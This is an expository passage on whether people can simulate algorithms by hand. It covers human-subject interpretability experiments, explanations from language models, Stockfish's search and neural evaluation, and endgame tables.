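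Turing's chess knowledge may have made it harder for him to follow the program accurately. He based the rules on an analysis of his own thinking and called the result "a caricature of my own play", so he usually had an opinion about the right move before he had finished the calculation. A clerk who knew how the pieces move but not which openings are sensible would have had less reason to pass over the pawn move to e3. Turing seems to have predicted the program's first move and recorded the prediction as though he had worked through the calculation.

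A second person working independently would have caught many such slips, but this would have doubled the time spent. Even without arithmetical errors, two careful people could still have disagreed about whether an undefended pawn counts as an undefended piece.

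## Experiments in which people work through a model

Turing was one man following rules he had written himself, so his mistakes are weak evidence of how accurately other people would follow an algorithm. Researchers have since tested several thousand people, though on models much smaller than a chess search.

The usual test is forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person receives an input and an explanation, which may be the model itself, and has to state the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output. Many later experiments instead change the input and ask for the new output.

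Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for evaluation without people, in which a researcher measures a property of the model, such as sparsity, as a proxy for how well people would understand it. They considered this most appropriate after experiments with people had validated the proxy. The number of leaves in a chess search is one such proxy.

Forward simulation checks only the answer, so a person can also pass by guessing correctly or by predicting the output without working through the model. How close the test comes to Lipton's definition depends on the experiment. A worksheet that leads people through every multiplication comes very close. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), by contrast, participants had no calculation to carry out. They looked at graphs with highlighted regions, practised with feedback and then predicted which of two classes an AI would choose.

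### What happens as the number of operations grows

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 online participants three models each to work through: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total to a probability. The neural network repeats similar sums in layers. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for each product and total. They gave a yes-or-no answer, then said what the answer would be after a change to one input, this time without blanks. The researchers invented the data so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. They also chose inputs for which guessing would be right half the time.

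These are the results for the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said that they had fully tried:

| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Because there were only two possible answers, these percentages overstate how many people completed the calculation. If everyone either did it correctly or guessed, 77 per cent correct would mean that 54 per cent did it correctly. The corresponding figures are 27 per cent for the logistic regression and 20 per cent for the neural network. Accuracy for the neural network with a changed input was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

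Slack and colleagues compared different types of model by counting the operations each performs on one input, rather than by measuring the model's size. They ran each model in plain Python and recorded every arithmetic operation and every true-or-false test. Each branching point in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing a branch. The end of the path takes two more, so a path with five branching points takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32.

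Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees, but showed no clear trend for the other two types of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that their operation counts covered too narrow a range, or that some people never understood the task. They also cite six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complex sets of rules took people longer but had no significant effect on accuracy.

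Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which led Slack and colleagues to suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. This limit is tentative because the neural networks and logistic regressions had operation counts that did not overlap, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model. The experiment also could not explore much larger models, because the researchers had planned to use data with ten inputs but reduced the maximum to five after pilot participants took too long.

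### Following a model without catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can simulate a model also know when to trust it. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. All four versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments in the test. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

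In the first experiment, people who were shown the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions most accurately. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, both groups would have done better to accept their model's predicted price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prices were much too high. People who saw the coefficients had the information they needed to find the mistake, but for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they stayed closer to the model's price than people who did not see them (p = 0.003). The result held in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices reduced to typical American levels.

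Information overload is the most likely reason that seeing the coefficients made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. People seem to have missed the unusual number of bathrooms because they were busy with the arithmetic. In the first two experiments, the version that displayed all eight coefficients was also the hardest to simulate, even compared with the black boxes.

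### Michie's test of whether a program can teach

People can follow a model's calculation without learning anything that improves their own decisions. Donald Michie made this kind of learning a criterion for machine learning. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 he distinguished three kinds of learning system. A weak system improves its predictions by learning from data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one communicates what it has learned so that people can use it, and they must perform better than people who study only the same examples.

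The first demonstration came thirty years later, when Muggleton and colleagues gave people a definition that a program had learned by inductive logic programming, a method that produces logical rules from examples. Participants could apply the definition to new cases, although they could not reliably infer the concept from the examples.

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then looked for cases in which such teaching makes people worse. They defined the effect of an explanation as

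effect = accuracy of people who saw it − accuracy of people who learned from examples alone

where both groups answer new questions after training. The explanation is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative.

### Two programs for noughts and crosses

The study used noughts and crosses. An earlier program, MIGO, had learned to win the game using only a list of legal moves and a test for whether a position is won. Ai and colleagues built a variant, MIPlain, that could also count pairs. A pair is two marks by the same player in a line whose third square is empty, so it threatens to win on the next move.

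Depth in this study means the number of moves the player needs to win. Depths 1, 2 and 3 correspond to one, three and five plies. In plain English, the programs learned these rules:

| Depth | MIGO | MIPlain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make a move that wins. | Make a move that wins. |
| 2 | Make a move after which the opponent can't win at once and every reply leaves you a winning move. | Make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves the opponent none. |
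| 3 | Make a move after which the opponent has no win in one or two moves and every reply leaves you one. | Make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Once the opponent has blocked it, you can use the rule for depth 2. |

MIGO's rules are short, but they restate minimax one ply at a time, so a person who applies them has to search. MIPlain's rules replace part of the search with a feature of the position, much as an evaluation function does.

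In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9 from top left to bottom right. X has square 1, O has square 2, and it is X's turn. X takes the centre, square 5, which makes one pair and threatens square 9. O has to block there. X then takes square 4 and has two pairs, one needing square 6 and the other square 7, while O has none. O can block only one of them, so X wins.

A person who counts pairs checks three positions in this line: after X's move, after O's block and after X's second move. MIGO's rule requires proving that every reply by O loses. Even a person who always picks X's best move has to check nine lines. In five of them O fails to block square 9 and loses at once, and the other four follow the block. A person who doesn't know X's best moves might have to check up to 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 2,520 sequences.

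### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" that limits both the length of the rules and the work of applying them.

The first bound concerns learning. A learned program consists of clauses, each a single logical statement. If n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group can comprehend, the bound on the number of possible programs is

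B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a clause, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the maximum number of conditions in a clause. For this game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so B = 32ⁿ. Each extra clause therefore multiplies the number of possibilities by 32. The theory predicts that an explanation which exceeds the bound does harm, because people learn only part of it.

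The second bound is on the memory needed to execute the rules. Ai and colleagues assign a number to everything a person has to keep in mind while applying them. A board counts as 10, one for the board itself and one for each square, and finding a single legal move counts as 34. An explanation brings no benefit unless the total for its rules is lower than the total for solving the problem with the fewest basic concepts, which here means MIGO's program.

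By this measure, MIPlain's rules take less work to apply than MIGO's at depths 2 and 3, but not at depth 1, where the two are identical. The measure somewhat understates the work MIPlain's rules require, because it treats counting pairs as a single step. A person has to inspect up to eight lines to count them, and may miss one.

### Better at depth 2, worse at depth 3

In three preliminary trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect on undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school or online workers. Ai and colleagues suspected that the adults already knew the game too well and that the amount of information overwhelmed the pupils. They therefore disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players win by occupying all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares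 and the winning combinations are the same, but most no longer form visible lines.

Participants learned the rules of the game and what a pair is, then chose the best move in 15 positions, five at each depth. During training, they chose between two moves in each of nine other positions and were told which was right. Half of the participants also saw text and pictures that explained the answer with MIPlain's rules and contrasted good moves with bad ones. Everyone was then tested again on rotated and reflected versions of the first 15 positions.

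The main analysis covered 58 online workers, 29 in each group, whose scores on the first test were close to the average. These are the results on the second test:

| Depth | Plies to the win | Plies examined with pair counting | Clauses | People who saw explanations did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No better |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Better (p = 0.028) |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | Worse (p = 0.005) |

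At depth 3, the two groups started at the same level. After training, the group given explanations played winning positions less well than before, even though the rules it had received for them were correct.

The evidence for harm at depth 3 is stronger than the evidence for benefit at depth 2. A standard correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, which only the result at depth 3 meets. A second sample, of students at the University of Bamberg, showed no significant effect, but after some students dropped out, it compared only two people who had learned alone with seven who had seen explanations, which is too few to settle the question.

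A different sample of 30 online workers and the 13 students described their strategies in writing, which gives some idea of why depth 3 was so hard. At depth 2, nine of the 23 answers from students who had seen explanations stated the rule clearly and completely, compared with one of nine from students who had not. At depth 3, none of the 86 answers from the two samples did. One participant passed up an immediate win to block the opponent, which fits the idea that people had learned fragments of the strategy.

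The results agree with the cognitive window, but they are not an independent test of it. Ai and colleagues estimated the limit on length from these written answers, which people gave after studying the rules. They put the limit at two clauses for the online workers and four for the students. The rules for depth 3 have seven clauses, which exceeds both limits, but any limit from two to six would have fitted equally well. The result at depth 1 is also weak support, because a study with 29 people in each group could easily miss a small benefit.

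The study shows that even rules with a shortcut can do harm once they are long enough. It doesn't show that people learn pair counting more easily than minimax, because no participant studied MIGO's rules, which served only as the standard for calculating costs.

The harm may depend partly on the order in which people learn the rules. In a later study, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people without a programming background to sort objects by weight. Those who first learned to merge two sorted groups did better than those who began with sorting, and some rediscovered the strategy of dividing the problem into smaller ones. Someone who had mastered the depth-2 rule might therefore be able to follow the depth-3 rule, which uses it as the last step.

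### Explanations from language models

Experts wrote the templates that turned MIPlain's rules into English. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) instead used language models for this step, to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit. The best strategy is to choose a test that rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever its result. Participants learned this strategy on circuits, then had to apply it to circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through an ordered list.

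Three language-model judges, two of which had also generated explanations, rated the generated explanations above hand-written templates of the kind that had helped people in earlier studies. In the trial with people, the generated explanations gave no advantage over learning from examples alone. Short explanations by experts helped only participants who had performed better at the start. The study describes its results as exploratory, but they agree with the Island Game that an explanation can be accurate and detailed and still be too much for the people using it. Judges without human memory limits may well prefer the longer version.

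Most recent work on language models uses "simulatability" differently. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. Nobody works through the model's calculations, which would be infeasible with billions of parameters. This method grew out of experiments such as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which collected more than 2,100 responses to isolate the effect of explanations on prediction. It found that LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input, improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data.

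Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied a similar test to yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. People saw a question and a language model's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered question, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The researchers told them to predict the model's answer rather than give their own. Explanations made people more accurate, as well as language models that took the same test. The average gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted many answers without explanations.

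This is good evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful. Hong and Roth cite studies in which such explanations had little connection with how the model reached its answer. A chess coach could explain the moves of a program that only counts pieces by talking about a pin, and the explanation would pass the same test if it led people to expect the right moves.

The kind of explanation also affects how well a model's behavior can be predicted. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage test to compare a model's own reasoning with verbal lists of the input features that mattered most. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, the model's reasoning helped prediction much more. Researchers increasingly use language models instead of people in such tests, because large human studies are difficult to run. But a language model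 can score well without using the explanation, for example by working out the answer itself, and a high score is then weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

The 2025 and 2026 studies show that people can predict some behaviour of a system far too large to simulate, but they don't overturn the earlier results. The trial with circuits adds to the evidence that longer explanations are not always better for learners.

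### From small models to chess

None of these experiments used chess. The most direct comparison is by number of operations, and it is rough. At each leaf of a two-ply search, a person has to work out a score and compare it with the lowest so far, which takes at least two operations. The full search of 1,225 leaves then takes about 2,450 operations, and the best possible pruning reduces this to 138. Both figures are above the 100 operations at which Slack and colleagues suspected people begin to struggle.

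The shortcut through captures brings the program close to that limit. It takes one addition, one subtraction and one comparison for each of 35 moves, or 105 operations. This count leaves out finding the captures, but a chess player may see them at a glance. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected experience to affect which pieces of information a user can handle as a unit. Slack's participants had no such advantage because they were multiplying meaningless numbers. An experienced player with the rules on paper would probably do better, although such a player may also guess, as Turing's first move suggests.

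The Island Game is a better guide to what people can learn and then use without notes. Explanations did harm at five plies, even though a position with seven empty squares allows at most 2,520 sequences of that length, compared with about 52.5 million in chess if every position has 35 moves. This suggests that most people would retain only fragments of a five-ply chess search after a brief explanation. It doesn't prove that they couldn't follow one with written instructions, since they wouldn't have to remember the whole procedure.

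Shortcuts are also less reliable in chess. In noughts and crosses, a player who can't win at once is still certain to win if they can make two pairs and leave the opponent none. The nearest equivalent in chess is a fork, but the opponent may capture the forking piece, or move one of the attacked pieces with check and save the other on the next move. A person can easily learn a rule such as "look for a fork", but still has to search to be sure that the fork works.

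The apartment experiments are relevant to a different problem, which is noticing when the program is wrong. The two-ply program's arithmetic is correct, but its error comes from leaving out recaptures, much as the price model left out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. A person busy scoring hundreds of leaves may accept that White's guarded knight is lost, even though they would see the recapture at once in their own game. If the apartment results carry over, it should help to look at the position before calculating, or to have someone point out the guarded piece.

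A direct test would give chess players the complete rules of a shallow program and ask them to work out its moves. With 35 legal moves instead of two possible answers, guessing would rarely succeed. The experiment would need positions in which the program plays badly, because a good player could find its good moves without simulating the program.

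## Why a full-strength engine cannot be followed by hand

Nobody could run such a test with Stockfish, a free chess engine that regularly wins the engine championships. Its developers released the current version, Stockfish 19, on 5 September 2026, according to the release note in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026), a page from the testing site Next Chess Move. Stockfish still searches a game tree with alpha-beta pruning and applies an evaluation function at the leaves. The length of this calculation is not the only reason a person cannot follow it.

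### How Stockfish chooses a move

Stockfish searches one ply deep, then two, then three, until its time runs out, a procedure called iterative deepening. It uses the results of each round to choose which moves to try first in the next, which makes pruning more effective. In each position, it usually starts with the best move from an earlier search, then tries promising captures, then the quiet moves that have worked best elsewhere in the tree.

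Stockfish also keeps a table of positions it has already searched. Suppose White moves the king to f1, Black moves the king to h8 and White moves the knight to b3. White could move the knight first and the king second and reach the same position, so the engine can look up the earlier result. The table can hold a position's evaluation, its best move and earlier limits on its score, according to *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a modified Stockfish 15 that the benchmarking organisation SPEC uses to test processors.

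An engine searches some moves more deeply than others. The Stockfish FAQ explains that pruning drops unpromising moves, at least until a later round, while reductions search them less deeply. Extensions search important moves, such as checks, more deeply. "Depth 20" is therefore the name of a round in which most branches end long before 20 plies and many others go past it.

At the end of a branch, Stockfish follows captures until the position is quiet, much as Turing and Shannon proposed, so it doesn't count the guarded knight as lost. The anonymous *Comprehensive Guide to Stockfish Search Development* estimates that about a quarter of evaluations happen in this capture search. A neural network supplies the scores, and the engine combines them by minimax. When time runs out, it plays the best move it has found.

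### The number of positions

The Stockfish developers' FAQ treats a search to depth 24, or a search of a million positions, as shallow analysis. Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions a second on the most powerful hardware, and a benchmark in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251102-1504* (2025) averaged about 296 million. For deep searches by version 15.1, the FAQ puts the branching factor, the average factor by which the number of positions grows with each ply, at about 1.5. At that rate, a search to depth 50 would cover 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million, positions.

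These are the times a person would need at ten seconds a position, the rate assumed earlier for counting pieces, without breaks:

| Search | Positions | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Two-ply piece counter, no pruning | 1,225 | 3.4 hours |
| Stockfish, shallow analysis | 1 million | 116 days |
| Four-ply piece counter, no pruning | 1.5 million | 174 days |
| Stockfish, one second on the fastest hardware | 500 million | 158 years |
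| Stockfish, depth 50 | 640 million | 200 years |

Stockfish's shallow analysis, to depth 24, covers fewer positions than the piece counter's full four-ply search, but the number of positions is not the only obstacle to following it. A person would need far more than ten seconds to work out one of Stockfish's evaluations by hand, and its search is much harder to keep track of.

### Branches that affect one another

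A team of people could divide a plain minimax search, work on separate branches and combine the scores. They couldn't do this with Stockfish without changing the search, because what the engine finds in one branch affects how it searches the next. A stored result may end a search early or, as SPEC points out, cause the engine to extend it. The engine also reorders quiet moves as it learns which ones work. Stockfish 18 adjusts its evaluations according to patterns it has found during the search, so the score of a leaf can depend on what the engine searched before.

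Someone who wants to check a single score therefore needs to know what the table and the other records contained when the engine computed it, and the only way to work this out by hand is to follow the search from the start. The table may also hold results from earlier moves in the game. A full table has to overwrite old entries, so two copies of the engine with different table sizes may search different trees. The FAQ recommends 16 MB for ten-second games and 192 MB for three-minute games.

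Running the engine on several processor threads makes it harder still to follow. The threads work at the same time and share the table, so the order in which they read and write results varies from run to run. The same position can therefore produce different best moves on different runs, which sometimes surprises users. SPEC describes the methods of all the top engines as "not deterministic and cannot reasonably be made deterministic". To reproduce a run, a person would need a record of what each thread did and when, just as repeating a run of MCTS requires a record of the random draws.

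Stockfish is reproducible when it runs on one thread to a fixed depth, and SPEC uses it that way to test processors. But the developers recommend using nearly all available threads for the strongest play, so a user who wants a repeatable search has to give up some strength.

### Pruning rules that can be wrong

Unlike alpha-beta pruning, many of Stockfish's other rules skip branches that might change the result. One of them, null-move pruning, lets a player pass, which the rules of chess forbid, and searches the resulting position to a reduced depth. If the player's position is still so good that the opponent would have avoided it, the engine drops the branch, because it assumes that some legal move is at least as good as passing.

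The null-move assumption fails in zugzwang, where every legal move makes the player's position worse. In the older Stockfish code quoted in the forum thread *What is verification search & what is it for ?*, the engine accepts most null-move results immediately when fewer than 12 plies remain. At greater depths, it first checks them with an ordinary search at reduced depth. This check makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

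A comparison with exact search shows how much depends on such rules. By the formula that Knuth and Moore proved, a 20-ply alpha-beta search with 35 moves in every position and perfect move ordering evaluates

2 × 35¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁵ leaves

At 500 million positions a second, even the minimum exact search to depth 20 would take about four months. If Stockfish reaches depth 24 in about a million positions, it needs fewer than that to reach depth 20, which is less than a five-billionth of the minimum for an exact search.

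Some of the difference involves no guessing, because the table saves the engine from searching the same position repeatedly and many positions have fewer than 35 moves. The FAQ also overstates how much the engine guesses when it compares the branching factor of 1.5 with the 20 to 40 legal moves in a typical position and concludes that Stockfish throws away more than 90 per cent of them. Perfect alpha-beta pruning alone would reduce 35 to about 5.9, its square root, with no risk. Only the further reduction from 5.9 to 1.5 requires stored results and fallible rules, but over 20 plies that reduction is still enormous.

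The evidence for these rules is statistical. Developers test a change by having the new version play the old one, typically over tens of thousands of games, to see whether results improve. Passing this test shows that a rule helps on average, but not whether it was right to discard a particular reply in the position on the board. As a consequence, according to the FAQ, Stockfish misses some short checkmates until it reaches high depths, though plain minimax would have found them much earlier.

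### A score without readable terms

Stockfish once had an evaluation function that a chess player could read. Experts wrote it in terms of chess concepts and tuned it through test games, as described in Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. In 2020 the developers added a neural network as an alternative, and in Stockfish 16.1 they removed the hand-written version.

The network's inputs still have a meaning. One group records where each piece stands in relation to a king. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes another group, made up of pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second stands on. In the knight position, Black's bishop on g7 and White's knight on d4 form such a pair. Stockfish 19 adds pairs of pawns.

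The inputs' meaning gets lost in the network's calculations. In November 2025 the developers put the network's size at around 150 MB. If each weight takes one or two bytes, it has 75 to 150 million weights. The developers have since removed some inputs and added others, so this is only a rough guide to version 19. The network is small by current AI standards, and only a fraction of the weights apply to any one position. A move changes few of the inputs, so the engine updates the large first layer instead of recalculating it and recomputes only the small layers that follow. This makes the network fast enough for a search, but a person would still have to do thousands of multiplications to get one score, far more than the limit of about 100 operations that Slack and colleagues suggested.

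A person who worked through the network's arithmetic by hand would learn the position's score and little else. A reader of Shannon's evaluation function could see that a doubled pawn lowered the score by half a point. In the network, the effect of a doubled pawn is spread over many weights and depends on the other pieces, so no single number represents it. In Lipton's terms, the network's inputs are decomposable but its calculation is not.

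Knowing where the weights came from doesn't help much either. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions that they had scored with a network from another engine, Leela Chess Zero. The weights therefore depend partly on a second network that is no easier to read.

In Stockfish, a score of +1 used to mean an extra pawn. It now means a 50 per cent chance of winning, based on a statistical model of games that the engine played against itself. This definition is clear, but it only describes how positions with that score tend to turn out, so a reader can't tell from the score what is good about a particular position.

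### Why the principal variation is not a proof

The principal variation that Stockfish displays next to the score contains only one reply at each of the opponent's turns, but justifying the move requires an answer to every possible reply. Over 20 plies, Black moves ten times. If Black has 35 possible replies each time, showing that White can get at least the stated score takes 35¹⁰ lines, about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, and the principal variation is only one of them.

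A player who doubts the line can enter a different reply and see how the engine responds, which is often the most useful thing to do. But the response is another principal variation with the same gaps. A 20-ply line also has 34 alternatives at each of Black's ten turns, so there are 340 replies to try before considering any alternatives within the new lines.

Stockfish's MultiPV setting can also display several candidate moves at once, each with its own line. The developers advise leaving it at one because the extra lines take resources away from the search for the best move, so a user who asks for more alternatives may get a worse answer.

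The later moves in the line are also less reliable than the first. In a 20-ply search, the engine looks about 20 plies ahead to choose the first move, but only about two plies ahead to choose the eighteenth. Players who follow a long variation to its end and judge the final position may be studying moves that neither side should play.

Printing out the whole search would not provide the missing proof either. Stockfish searched many of Black's replies only briefly and others not at all, so the complete tree would be evidence for the move that partly depends on the assumptions built into the pruning rules.

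### Checkmates that a person can check

The complete proof of a forced checkmate can fit on a line or two. Suppose White has a king on h1 and rooks on a6 and b5, and Black has only a king, on e7. White moves the b5 rook to b7, giving check. That rook now covers the seventh row and the other covers the sixth, so Black's king has to go to d8, e8 or f8. In each case White moves the a6 rook to a8, which is checkmate.

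Those three lines prove that White wins. White has 30 other legal moves in the first position, but the proof can leave them out because no result is better than a win. The proof doesn't need an evaluation function either, because the rules of chess define checkmate. The principal variation would show only one of the three lines.

The length of such a proof depends on how many replies the losing side has. Proving a mate in n moves takes r^(n−1) lines if the losing side has r replies each time. A mate in five therefore takes 16 lines with two replies each time and about 1.5 million with 35. Mates that a person can verify tend to consist of checks and other threats that leave few replies.

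A person can verify a mate the engine has found without trusting the fallible rules it may have used to decide where to look. Programmers take care to preserve this property. The older code in the forum thread, for example, doesn't return a mate score that rests only on letting a player skip a turn. According to the notes for Stockfish 17.1, principal variations with mate scores have also continued all the way to the mate since version 17. The absence of a mate score is much less reliable, because the engine may have pruned the winning move.

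### What complexity theory says about chess

Counting only captures made the two-ply search easy, but no shortcut can do the same for perfect play in chess generalised to boards of any size. In *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n*, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein (1981) proved that deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Any method that is always correct must therefore take exponentially longer on some positions as the board grows.

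The theorem describes how the work grows as the board gets larger, so it doesn't establish how hard chess is on an 8 × 8 board. Because ordinary chess has a finite number of positions, Shannon's dictionary would give the right move in a single lookup. A short set of rules for perfect play might also exist, but nobody has found one, and the obstacle in practice is the number of positions.

The result also assumes that games can be very long. If a draw rule limited their length to a polynomial in the size of the board, the problem would be in PSPACE, which most researchers believe is a smaller class.

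The theorem implies that if every winning position on large boards had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, EXPTIME would equal NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have such proofs. Most researchers doubt that the two are equal, but nobody has proved that they differ. The mate with two rooks is probably unusual in having a short proof.

### What each ply is worth

Simulating a program by hand requires a shallow search, and a shallow search loses games. Elo, the standard rating scale for playing strength, expresses how many. If one player is rated D points above another, the expected score is

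1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76 per cent.

Diogo Ferreira (2013) measured how search depth affects the playing strength of the engine Houdini. He estimated that each additional ply between depths 6 and 20 added about 66 rating points, raising the rating from about 1,970 to about 2,890, roughly the difference between a good club player and a world champion. At that rate, an engine that searches one ply deeper than an otherwise identical opponent would score about 59 per cent.

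Older programs gained more from each ply. When Ken Thompson had his program Belle play itself at different depths in the early 1980s, an extra ply was worth roughly 200 points, and the gains shrank as the depth increased. The most recent figure is an informal one from a contributor to the forum thread *Multi-Threading at Root* (2025), who estimated that an extra ply in Stockfish is worth 50 to 70 points, assuming that doubling an engine's speed is worth 50 to 80. The contributor treated an extra ply as worth slightly more than a doubling, but with the post's branching factor of 1.8 it should be worth slightly less, or about 42 to 68 points.

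The return on an extra ply seems to have fallen steeply, but the return on extra computation may have fallen much less, because an extra ply now multiplies the work by a smaller factor. Belle searched nearly every move, so each ply multiplied its work by about 5.9 even with perfect pruning, or about 2.6 doublings. At 200 points per ply, that is about 78 points per doubling, which is within the range that the forum post assumes for Stockfish.

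Other evidence does suggest that extra depth matters less as searches get deeper. When researchers ran the engine Crafty to depths of 18 and 20 plies, the chance that another ply would produce a new best move fell exponentially with depth, and it fell faster in positions near the end of the game. Draws also narrow the rating gaps between strong engines. The Stockfish FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner clearly outplayed its opponent, but its score of 58.5 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 60 rating points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390. To reduce this effect, testers often start games from positions that favour one side.

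No measurement shows exactly how much playing strength is lost when a modern engine is replaced with a program that a person can follow. Extending Ferreira's line down to two plies gives a loss of almost 1,200 Elo points compared with a 20-ply search, which means an expected score of about one point in a thousand games. This probably understates the loss, because the gain per ply tends to be larger at low depths. The estimate is also for Houdini, which even at two plies would follow captures to quiet positions and use an evaluation function with many terms, while the piece counter does neither.

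## Strong play without search: endgame tables and neural networks

A program that searches only two plies plays badly because it has to calculate everything during the game. Other programs do most of the computation beforehand. An endgame table stores the result of every position with only a few pieces on the board, and a neural network can learn to estimate what another engine's search would find. A program using either one can choose a strong move after looking one ply ahead. People still can't follow such a program, but for reasons other than the size of its search tree.

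### Tables computed backwards from checkmate

An endgame table is a small part of the dictionary that Shannon dismissed. It covers only positions with certain pieces, such as king and rook against king, but it covers all of them, and its entries are exact. Programs build it by retrograde analysis, which starts from the end of the game:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. Mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
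2. If the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, mark the position as won.
3. If the side to move has legal moves and all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent, mark the position as lost.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws.

Suppose White has a king on g6 and a rook on a8, and Black has a king on g8. With Black to move, this is checkmate. If the rook is still on a1 with White to move, White wins in one ply by moving it to a8. If Black's king is on h8 instead, with Black to move, the king can only go to g8, so Black loses in two plies. If Black's king is on h8 and White's is on f6, with White to move, White's king can go to g6 and reach that lost position, so White wins in three. When a capture or promotion changes the pieces, the program consults a smaller table it has already built.

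Three pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 ways. Either side may be to move in each arrangement, which gives about 500,000 positions, some of them illegal. Each extra piece multiplies the total by roughly 60. The widely used Syzygy tables cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and hold about 424 trillion positions in roughly 18 terabytes. The entries compress well, to about a third of a bit per position.

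To choose a move, a program tries each legal move, converts the resulting position into a number and looks up the table entry with that number. It then plays the move with the best result. A person could do the same with a printed copy. At 500 entries a page, the table for king and rook against king would fill about 1,000 pages, and finding the entries for 20 legal moves would take several minutes. The seven-piece tables would fill about 850 billion pages.

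As with Shannon's dictionary, finding one move in the table takes little computation, but nobody could take in the whole table. It is therefore simulatable under Lipton's subtype based on computation but not under the one based on size. A person may also learn little from simulating a program. With the table, someone can carry out every step and arrive at a perfect move, yet know only that it wins. Some wins with seven pieces take more than 500 moves, and the table contains no explanation for any of them.

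### Turning a table into rules

Some parts of a table do reduce to a rule. Chess players use one to judge whether a lone king can catch a running pawn. For a White pawn on a4, they picture a square with corners at a4, a8, e8 and e4. When it is Black's turn, the king can catch the pawn if it can step into that square, which it can do from f4 but not from g4. This rule replaces thousands of entries for pawns on different squares. But if White's king is on b7, where it protects the pawn's path, the pawn promotes even when Black's king starts on f4. Adding exceptions for cases like this makes the rule longer.

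Donald Michie used the term "human window" for the range such rules should fall within. A person cannot memorize a full table or carry out a deep search, so a usable description has to require less memory than the table and less calculation than the search. The cognitive window that Ai and colleagues later tested is based on a similar idea.

Ross Quinlan's program ID3, which learns decision trees from examples, was an early attempt to find such a description. Researchers used it to classify endgame positions by the number of moves to a win, based on board features they had chosen carefully. Chess experts still had difficulty understanding the trees, and Ai and colleagues attribute this to the trees' complexity. Each test in a tree had a chess meaning, and classifying a position meant following one path, but the experts couldn't turn the whole tree into a strategy.

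Alen Shapiro tried to solve this with structured induction, which he applied to endings with king and rook against king and pawn. An expert first divided the problem into named subproblems, and the program then learned a small tree for each. The main tree could include a test whose result came from another small tree. The expert supplies much of the structure, so the method doesn't extract a readable strategy from the table by itself.

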